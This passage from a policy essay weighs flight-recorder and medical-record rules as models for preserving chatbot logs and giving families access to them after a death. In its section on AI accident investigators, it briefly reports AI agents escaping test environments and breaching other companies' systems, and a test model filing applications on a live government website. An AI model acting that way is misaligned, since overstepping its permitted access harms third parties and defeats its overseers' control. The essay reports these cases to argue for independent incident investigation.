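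Both recorders work in a loop, replacing the oldest data once their memory is full. The voice recorder runs whenever the aircraft has power. The first models, in the 1960s, held 30 minutes of sound, and later US rules required two hours. A crash that cuts the power preserves the last two hours, but after a safe landing the recorder can keep running at the gate and record over the evidence.

### The Alaska Airlines door plug

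On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Under the airline's manual, the crew should have cut power to the voice recorder as soon as possible, but they didn't, and maintenance staff arrived too late to save the recording. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told reporters, "There was nothing on the cockpit voice recorder" (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

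According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the surviving cockpit audio began about an hour and 20 minutes after the blowout. Without the earlier audio, investigators could not establish why the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to talk over the intercom, so they could not tell whether airlines needed better equipment, procedures or training.

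Investigators found out why the door plug came off Alaska Airlines Flight 1282. The flight data recorder still had data from the whole flight, and they determined from the metal around the bolt holes that four bolts had been missing before the plug moved. Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory without making the required record, and the NTSB never learned who had opened it. No recorder on the aircraft could have supplied that missing information, just as no chat log can reveal an undocumented change to the model.

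The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018, including this one, that were hampered because a voice recording had been overwritten. Ten concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. A near miss of this kind leaves no wreckage, and the aircraft involved may fly on. In three of the ten, the NTSB was notified late.

### From 2 hours to 25

ICAO adopted a 25-hour standard for cockpit voice recorders in 2016. The NTSB asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018, after an Air Canada crew in San Francisco mistook a taxiway for the runway and descended to less than 100 feet above the ground, over waiting aircraft. By the time the airline's managers learned how serious the incident was, the recording was gone. Congress required 25-hour recorders in May 2024, four months after the Alaska accident, and the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)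 Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extended the requirement to more aircraft.

| Rule | Aircraft | When 25 hours becomes compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO, for commercial transport, and the European Union | Over 27,000 kg | If built after 1 January 2021 |
| US Congress | Airliners | If built from 16 May 2025, and by 16 May 2030 for older ones |
| FAA | At least 27,000 kg, with 29 seats or fewer | If built from 2 February 2027 |
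| FAA | Lighter aircraft that already need a voice recorder | If built from 2 February 2029 |

Cost was a small obstacle for new aircraft, because a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. The FAA estimated that replacing the recorders in the existing fleet would cost about $582 million, and its own rule did not require the replacement.

Privacy was more contentious, and 37 of the 114 comments on the proposal raised it. Pilots and their unions feared that recordings would leak, or that employers and prosecutors would use them against crews. Some commenters pointed out that a 25-hour recording would include earlier flights unrelated to the accident. Others argued that pilots will talk less openly if they expect someone to listen to the recordings, which is dangerous in a cockpit.

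The FAA replied that its regulations forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or take action against their licences, and that nobody had reported it leaking one. It added that it has no authority over what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back. A limit on the investigator does not restrict the company that owns the record, and the same would be true of chat logs.

### After an accident

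In the United States the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The airline notifies the NTSB immediately and preserves the recorders. It must keep the voice recording for at least 60 days, or longer if the authorities ask.
2. The NTSB takes the recorder to its own laboratory. The board is an independent agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). It doesn't write the safety rules.
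3. A small group listens and agrees on a transcript. It usually includes people from the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. Under the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019), the board can discipline staff who release any of it without permission.
4. The board publishes the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or together with most of its other factual reports.
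5. The board publishes its conclusion about the probable cause and recommends changes.

Section 1114 of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code forbids the NTSB to release any part of a cockpit recording, but requires it to publish the relevant parts of the transcript. Investigators treat even the transcript with caution. *Cockpit Voice Recorder Group Chairman's Factual Report* (Brazy, 2000), which published the transcript from an Alaska Airlines crash off California, warned that excerpts could mislead and that nobody should draw conclusions from the transcript alone. Neither side in the Raine case has attached such a warning to its figures.

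### What courts may use

Section 1154 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code keeps cockpit recordings out of ordinary discovery. A judge may release one only after listening to it in private and finding that the published transcript doesn't give the requesting party enough information for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary to provide it. If the recording no longer exists, the same test applies to the unpublished parts of the transcript. The judge must also issue a protective order and seal anything that becomes evidence.

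No rule like section 1154 applied when judges ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. Such a rule would have required the judges to ask whether the publishers could get a fair trial with less.

Another part of section 1154 bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Lawyers can generally still use the facts that individual investigators collected, but they have to prove the cause themselves.

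Other countries follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The annex allows a cockpit recording or a witness's statement to be used for purposes other than the investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and future ones. If someone wants the material for a trial, the authority must also find that an important fact can't be established without it.

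After a jet crashed at an air show in Shoreham, England, in August 2015, killing 11 men, the police asked for the accident investigators' material. The High Court gave them film from privately fitted cockpit cameras but not the pilot's statements to investigators, because releasing those might lead witnesses in later cases to refuse to talk. A chat log is closer to the film, since the user wrote it for their own purposes before anyone was investigating. Statements by an AI company's safety staff to an investigator would be closer to the pilot's statements.

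### Which features could carry over to chat logs

The easiest flight recorder rule to apply to chatbots would be the one that specifies what must be recorded. Just as the FAA does for aircraft, a regulator could list what every chatbot company must record, such as the exact model version, the system prompt and the result of each safety check. Tamper-evident agent logs already use a fixed list of fields. Most of these items reveal little about the user, so a company could keep them for much longer than it keeps the conversation. The regulator would need to revise the list often because chatbots change faster than aircraft.

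Automatic preservation after an accident would only partly work for chatbots, because a company may never learn that a user has died, whereas an airline will almost certainly know about a crash. Once the company does learn of a death, the law could require it to suspend deletion for that account. Alaska Airlines' response to the door plug accident is a useful model. Because pilots are preoccupied after an emergency, the airline made dispatchers and maintenance controllers responsible for saving the recording too. A chatbot company could likewise make its support staff and safety reviewers responsible for preserving logs, so that preservation didn't depend on the user's family knowing what to ask for.

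Independent custody of chatbot logs could work for the most serious cases. UK preservation notices leave a dead child's data with the company, whereas the NTSB takes the flight recorder. An investigator could take an exact copy of the chatbot log, along with the safety flags and staff notes, before the company chose what to show. The investigator would also need a legal right to test the model and staff able to do it. Without these, the investigator would end up with a low-confidence conclusion, like the regulator in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case.

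Limits on use are harder to apply to chatbot logs. They would suit the logs of people who have nothing to do with a dispute, but if a family had to meet the section 1154 test to get their son's conversations, the rule would mostly protect the company they were suing. This problem is smaller in aviation because section 1154 covers only voice and video recorders. Someone suing over a crash can use ordinary discovery to seek the flight data, which show what the aircraft did.

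In a chat log, the user's messages resemble the cockpit voice recording, and the system's replies, model version and safety flags resemble the flight data. A court could therefore make the replies easier to obtain than the user's messages. The replies would still reveal some of what the user said, since chatbots often repeat what users have just told them. But the separation would help someone attacked by a user, who needs to know what the chatbot encouraged and has less claim to other details of the user's life.

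Separating findings from blame would work well in chatbot investigations if the law protected only the investigator's conclusions. Investigators could still say who was at fault, as the NTSB did when it attributed the door plug accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. Some Boeing workers had feared reprisals for speaking up, and the board thought this might discourage anyone who knew more about the plug from coming forward. A reviewer at an AI company who saw a dangerous chat and did nothing would have similar reasons to keep quiet. If the law also shielded the log itself to encourage reviewers to speak openly, families would lose their best evidence.

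### Where the comparison fails

Pilots know the cockpit is recorded, accept this as part of the job and can discuss private matters such as their marriages elsewhere. Chatbot users are often at home, and may have opened the app to discuss those same matters. Pilots also have a protection that users with saved chats lack, because the recorder continually overwrites old audio and erases nearly every flight without anyone having heard it.

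The NTSB deals with roughly 1,200 civil aviation accidents a year. Mengesha and colleagues estimated roughly 4 million bad responses for 2025. If each counted as an accident, a board with the NTSB's caseload could examine about one in 3,300. It would need a threshold for investigation, such as death or serious injury, and would learn little about common harms below it.

Harm from a chatbot can also go unnoticed for months. A 25-hour loop is long enough only when someone notices the accident within a day or so. In the invented case of Anna, whose family first heard about her chats on day 40, such a loop would have saved none of them. Extending the loop to several months would in effect set a minimum retention period for everyone's conversations, and would face the same objections as any such requirement.

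Aircraft faults can also develop slowly. The door plug had moved upwards by fractions of an inch over earlier flights, and the data engineers used to study this movement covered only the last nine of the aircraft's 154 flights. Investigators could still examine the scratched metal, whereas a deleted conversation usually leaves no comparable evidence.

### Proposals for an AI accident investigator

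The idea of an accident board for AI is several years old. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency that would look for the root cause of significant incidents and recommend changes. CSET also suggested exploring automated data collection, which comes close to a flight recorder. Ezell and colleagues want governments to make companies keep and share key data about incidents, as they do in aviation and finance. For the states, the Aspen Policy Academy has drafted an investigation procedure for Utah, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*

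Interest grew in 2026, after AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other companies' systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that the voluntary investigation afterwards was useful but too narrow. California officials decided the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

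Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported on 8 September that experts were calling for a new federal agency to investigate such cases. A week later, Sam Altman named the FAA and the NTSB as models for learning from AI accidents, some of which he considers unavoidable, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). The NTSB's work depends on its power to take evidence from the companies involved, so any plan that left OpenAI in charge of its own records would omit the more important part of the model.

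The US government has so far concentrated on reporting. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. A White House task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and appointed an official to design a process, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Hoefer argues that a shared factual record would make AI harms easier to deal with, but developers choose what to include in their own reports. In November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Because the proposal responds to hacking and outages, the board might never investigate a suicide.

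One objection to a government agency is that it would not be independent. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. The NTSB's independence also has limits, since President Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. But a company that pays for a private audit can usually decide what the auditor sees.

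Companies may also object that investigators would expose trade secrets. Aviation law addresses this concern in section 1114, which lets the NTSB share a trade secret only in limited circumstances, such as with a court that keeps it confidential, or with the public to protect health and safety. No comparable rule governs how an AI investigator handles a user's secrets. Any law creating an AI investigation agency would have to include one, or people might reasonably fear that the government was collecting their conversations.

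Papers also differ on how much power an investigator should have. The NTSB can only recommend changes. It asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018, but US airlines did not have to fit them to new aircraft until 2025, after Congress intervened. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which deals with national security, would let one agency obtain the information it needs and order AI companies to improve their safety procedures. That would be faster, but it would give companies more reason to hide what went wrong. *Beyond Training* (2026) instead uses aviation to argue for keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

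## How medical record rules compare

A hospital, like a chatbot company, keeps private records that may show whether it harmed someone. In the United States, patients can get a copy of their records without suing, and after a death the estate's representative can do the same. The representative doesn't have to show that the patient consented, but an estate that wants to read a dead user's chats generally has to show that the user did.

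### What US patients can obtain

The main federal law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its access rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access of individuals to protected health information* (2020), gives patients a right to inspect or copy their "designated record set" for as long as the provider keeps it. This set is the records that a provider or health insurer uses to make decisions about individuals. It includes doctors' notes, test results, X-rays and bills, according to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule.

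The provider has 30 days to respond. It can extend this once by another 30 days, but it must tell the patient in writing why it is late and when it will finish. Any fee must reflect the cost of copying, postage and similar expenses.

Patients have no right to psychotherapy notes, which a mental health professional writes about a counselling session and keeps separate from the main record. They also have no right to material that the provider compiled because it expected a lawsuit. They can still get the original records used to compile that material, so a hospital can't withhold a patient's chart by sending it to its lawyers.

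A provider may refuse access if a licensed health professional decides that access is reasonably likely to endanger the life or physical safety of the patient or someone else. A broader test of "substantial harm" applies to information about another person and to requests by a patient's representative. In all these cases, the person refused can ask for a review by a second professional, chosen by the provider, who took no part in the first decision. Some other refusals, such as those that protect a confidential source, do not carry this right to review. Whatever the reason, the provider must explain the refusal in writing and release as much of the rest of the record as it can.

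### How well the deadline works

On 27 August 2026 HHS announced its 55th enforcement action over patients' access to their records. In January 2023 a patient had asked Azul Vision, a California eye care company, for her records. She complained to HHS that April and received the records in January 2025. The company paid $50,000 and agreed to two years of monitoring.

Other providers have paid more. Concentra, an occupational health company, paid $112,500 in December 2025 over a patient who had requested records six times, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Health Company Pays $112,500 to Settle HIPAA Right to Access Enforcement Action*. HHS also lists a $200,000 penalty against Oregon Health & Science University in March 2025. The university had kept a patient's representative waiting, according to Accountable's *Recent HIPAA Violation Cases* (2026).

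Fifty-five actions since President Trump's first term is few for the whole country, and complaining did not get Azul Vision's patient her records quickly. But the records still existed when the company finally released them. If a chatbot company delayed for two years, it would ordinarily have erased its copy of a deleted chat in the first month. A right of access to chats would therefore also need a rule requiring the company to stop deleting as soon as it receives a request.

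### After a patient dies

HIPAA protects a patient's information for 50 years after death. During that time, the executor or administrator can exercise the patient's rights, including the right to a copy of the records, according to HHS's *Health Information of Deceased Individuals*. A hospital may share relevant information with relatives and friends who were involved in the patient's care, unless it knows that the patient objected.

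The hospital can also give records to a coroner without the family's permission. The Stored Communications Act, which may bar chatbot companies from disclosing users' messages, has no exception for coroners. A US coroner investigating a suicide could therefore find it easier to get a psychiatrist's records than the chatbot conversation from the night of the death.

HIPAA protects a patient's health information for 50 years after death, but it does not require anyone to keep the records that long. HHS's *Since the HIPAA Privacy Rule protects a decedent’s health information* confirms that a provider may destroy them once state or other law allows.

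### The UK right for people with a claim

The UK's *Access to Health Records Act 1990* lets a dead patient's personal representative (the executor or administrator) apply to see the patient's records. Anyone who may have a claim arising out of the death can also apply, even if they have no role in the estate. The holder normally has 40 days to respond, or 21 if the whole record was made in the 40 days before the request.

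In *Siobhan Tiffany Tubb & Anor v Rosmellyn Surgery*, District Judge Field (2025) had to decide how broad the second group is. Two sisters suspected that their mother had lacked the mental capacity to make her last will, which left everything to a third sister. The hospital gave them her records, but her GP surgery refused. The surgery's lawyers had argued that only dependants suing over a wrongful death could apply.

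Field ruled for the sisters, holding that the claim must have some causal connection with the death and be impossible without it. A dispute over a will meets both conditions because a will has no effect until the person dies. The decision comes from a county court, so it doesn't bind other judges, but Field knew of no earlier ruling on the question.

A chatbot law with the same wording would help many parents of dead users, including some who don't represent the estate. It would not help the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son held the ChatGPT account, because the estate's claim arises from her death rather than his. To include victims like Adams, the law would have to cover claims over any death or injury in which the user's conversations may have played a part.

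### How long hospitals keep records

Health authorities base minimum retention periods on how long a patient may need the record for treatment and how long someone might take to sue. NHS Digital's *Appendix II*, a retention schedule for the health service in England, sets a minimum of eight years for most adult records. Children's records last until the patient's 25th birthday, or 26th birthday if they were 17 when treatment ended. Mental health records last 20 years, or 10 years after death. GPs keep a dead patient's records for 10 years, by which time, according to the schedule, the legal reasons for keeping them should have lapsed.

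The United States has no single retention period for medical records. Hospitals must keep records for at least five years under the Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR § 482.24* (2020). Doctors who order or refer patients for services under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, must keep the supporting records for seven years. Those who don't can lose the right to bill Medicare, according to CMS's *Medical Record Maintenance & Access Requirements* (2026). States add their own rules, which often require children's records to be kept longer. In Alabama, for instance, hospitals keep a child's records until at least five years after the patient reaches adulthood, according to Health Information & the Law's *Medical Record Retention Required of Health Care Providers*.

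Some rules also preserve evidence that would otherwise be destroyed. Small rural hospitals must keep records beyond the usual six years if they may be needed in a pending case, according to FindLaw. Home care agencies must arrange for their records to be kept even if the agency closes, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. An AI start-up that goes out of business has no similar federal duty to keep its users' chats.

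If regulators based the retention period for chatbot logs on the time limits for lawsuits, it would be far longer than 30 days. In California, for example, a family generally has two years to sue over a wrongful death. Medical records are also kept because patients benefit when their next doctor can see an old diagnosis. That reason hardly applies to a deleted chat, since the user has usually decided that it has no further use.

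Even in medicine, the possibility of a lawsuit doesn't justify keeping everything. The NHS schedule allows sexual assault centres to keep records for 30 years because victims may take a long time to bring a case, but it warns that centres cannot keep them indefinitely on the chance that someone might.

### How records reach a court

A patient who suspects a mistake can read their medical record before deciding whether to sue. If the other side in a lawsuit wants the record, HIPAA lets the hospital disclose it under a court order. A lawyer's subpoena is generally not enough unless the hospital also receives assurance that the lawyer has tried to notify the patient or has asked for a protective order.

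HIPAA's rules might have given little protection to the people whose ChatGPT conversations went to the publishers suing OpenAI, because a judge ordered the disclosure. Medical privacy law gives patients less control over court-ordered disclosure than over routine sharing.

In England, a court can order a hospital to disclose records in a lawsuit between other people. As Field noted, the person who wants the records has to start the lawsuit first and usually pays the hospital's costs. A request under the 1990 Act is free and lets a family find out whether they have a case.

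### Why hospitals keep safety reviews separate

After a serious error, hospital staff often hold a private review to work out what went wrong. A nurse may admit to misreading a label, or a surgeon may criticise a colleague. Staff will probably be less frank if a lawyer can later read their words to a jury.

Under HIPAA, patients may have no right to see a hospital's peer review or patient safety files. HHS explains that these files may fall outside the designated record set because hospitals don't use them to make decisions about individual patients. Patients still have a right to see the medical facts behind a review. The UK's 1990 Act also excludes incident files held outside the health record, according to *Deceased patients*, guidance from the NHS trust Mersey Care.

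The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 also keeps many reviews out of court. It protects analysis that a hospital prepares for an outside patient safety organisation, but not the original medical record. The benefit is hard to measure because outsiders can't see whether staff speak more openly in protected reviews.

The drawbacks of protecting some hospital files from disclosure are easier to see than the benefits. A family may have to pay an expert to work out something the hospital already knows, and a hospital may be tempted to put embarrassing facts only in the protected file. In 2004, Florida voters amended the state constitution to give patients access to records of adverse medical incidents.

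HIPAA's distinction would work quite well for AI companies. When OpenAI's staff considered whether to report the future Tumbler Ridge attacker to the police, they were making a decision about one user, so their notes would belong in that user's record, along with the safety flag. If the company reviewed its reporting threshold after the attack, the law could protect that review.

### A bereaved parent's request

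In an invented case, Daniel, a 19-year-old American, dies by suicide on day 0 after five months of conversations with a chatbot. His mother, Ruth, becomes the administrator of his estate and on day 40 asks the company for the full history. The table shows what would happen if medical rules applied to chatbots, and what happens under the digital property act that most US states have adopted.

| | US medical rules | UK 1990 Act | US digital property act |
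|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Ruth, as administrator | Ruth, as administrator or because she may have a claim | Ruth, as administrator |
| When an answer is due | Day 70, or day 100 with an extension | Day 79 | Day 100, after which she can ask a court to enforce the request |
| What the company may withhold | Passages likely to cause substantial harm, and material prepared for a lawsuit | Passages about other people, passages Daniel expected her not to see, anything likely to cause serious harm, and anything irrelevant to a claim | All the messages, unless Daniel consented to disclosure or a court orders it |
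| Who hears an appeal | A second health professional chosen by the company, and Ruth can also complain to HHS | A court | A court |

The deadlines are similar, so the main difference is whether Ruth has a right to the messages. Under either set of medical rules, she would have that right by default, and the company would have to justify each omission.

Suppose Daniel wrote about his friend Leo's drug habits. Under the US medical rules, the company could withhold those messages only if a health professional thought that giving them to Ruth was likely to cause substantial harm. Under the UK Act, it would have to withhold anything that identified Leo unless he consented. The UK rule protects Leo better, but it could remove a lot of context from a long chat history.

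Suppose Daniel also told the chatbot that he had left university and that his mother must never find out. The UK Act would keep this from Ruth, because he gave the information expecting that she wouldn't see it. Field held that the patient's expectation must concern the particular applicant, as Daniel's would here, and that a general expectation of confidentiality is not enough.

This exception could hide important evidence. If the chatbot told Daniel he was right not to confide in his mother, she would need to see that reply and enough of his message to understand it. A chatbot law should let a court release such passages when they are relevant to the death. Under the UK Act, Daniel could also have blocked her request completely by having a note put in his record. Ruth would then have had to seek disclosure through a lawsuit.

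Daniel's chats are a poor match for psychotherapy notes, which are a therapist's private record of a session and which the patient may never see. Daniel wrote half of the conversation and could read the rest. The company might still argue that his chats should have the same protection because he used the chatbot as a therapist. If that argument succeeded, Ruth would lose her right to the conversations most likely to explain his death.

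Each appeal system would have a drawback for her. A reviewer chosen by the company could act quickly, but would be deciding whether to release evidence against the company. A court is independent and, under the UK Act, can read the disputed passages before deciding whether to show them to her, but it is slow. The sisters in Field's case first asked for their mother's records in January 2024 and won in May 2025.

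Access rules would not help Ruth get a temporary chat from the night Daniel died, because it would ordinarily be deleted before she asked for it. A hospital could not have destroyed his notes so soon. HIPAA gives patients a right to request corrections to their records, but not to have them erased.

### Whether HIPAA covers health chatbots

HIPAA applies to health insurers, firms that process medical claims, and healthcare providers that send certain transactions, such as bills, electronically. It also applies to companies that handle patient data for these organizations. Whether it covers a chatbot therefore depends on who offers the service, not on whether the conversation is about health.

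Five companies launched health AI products between January and March 2026, according to IAPP's *The health AI agent rush*. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records, opened to US adults in July, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* concludes that HIPAA does not cover the service because OpenAI neither treats patients nor runs it for a provider. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reaches the same conclusion about direct-to-consumer health apps in general.

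Amazon's Health AI is the most likely exception among the five. It began as a service for members of One Medical, which runs clinics. If One Medical offers the chatbot as part of its care, HIPAA probably applies to those conversations. Even then, patients would have a right to a copy only if One Medical used the conversations to make decisions about patients.

A patient who uploads a hospital record to ChatGPT Health creates a copy that HIPAA doesn't protect, although the hospital's copy stays protected. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, warned that OpenAI "is only bound by its own disclosures and promises", according to EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026). This slightly overstates the case, because OpenAI's *Health Privacy Policy* acknowledges that health data laws in Washington and Nevada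 may apply. But those are privacy laws, and neither requires OpenAI to keep a conversation for an investigator.

ChatGPT Health also has a feature to delete chats within 30 days, CyberScoop reports. If it misread a blood test and the user then deleted the chat, the hospital would still have the test result years later, but the chatbot's advice could be gone.

### Where the comparison fails

Clinicians write medical records as part of their job, and US hospitals must keep those records accurate, complete them promptly and identify who wrote each entry. Chatbot users have no such duty and usually don't mean to make a record. They joke, write fiction, exaggerate and ask questions for friends. If a psychiatrist notes that a patient has thought about suicide for two years, the psychiatrist has probably asked follow-up questions. The same statement in a chat might be true or might be a line for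 a fictional character.

But a chat log can be better evidence than a medical record of how someone was treated. Doctors write their own notes and may leave out their mistakes. Chatbot software normally stores each reply word for word, including harmful ones.

Medical records also cover a narrower range of subjects than chatbot logs. Patients know that a doctor is taking notes, and the notes mostly concern their care. A chat history may mix medical questions with a user's work, love life and religious doubts, so releasing all of it to a relative would usually reveal more than releasing a medical file.

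Someone would therefore have to decide which conversations a family needs. In an example from the General Medical Council's *Disclosing medical records after death*, guidance for UK doctors, a widower's lawyers ask for his wife's records. Her doctor sends only those about her final illness, which the doctor had already discussed with him. The doctor can make that choice because she knows the couple and the illness. An employee of a chatbot company would have to choose from thousands of a stranger's messages, and might not recognise the conversation that mattered.
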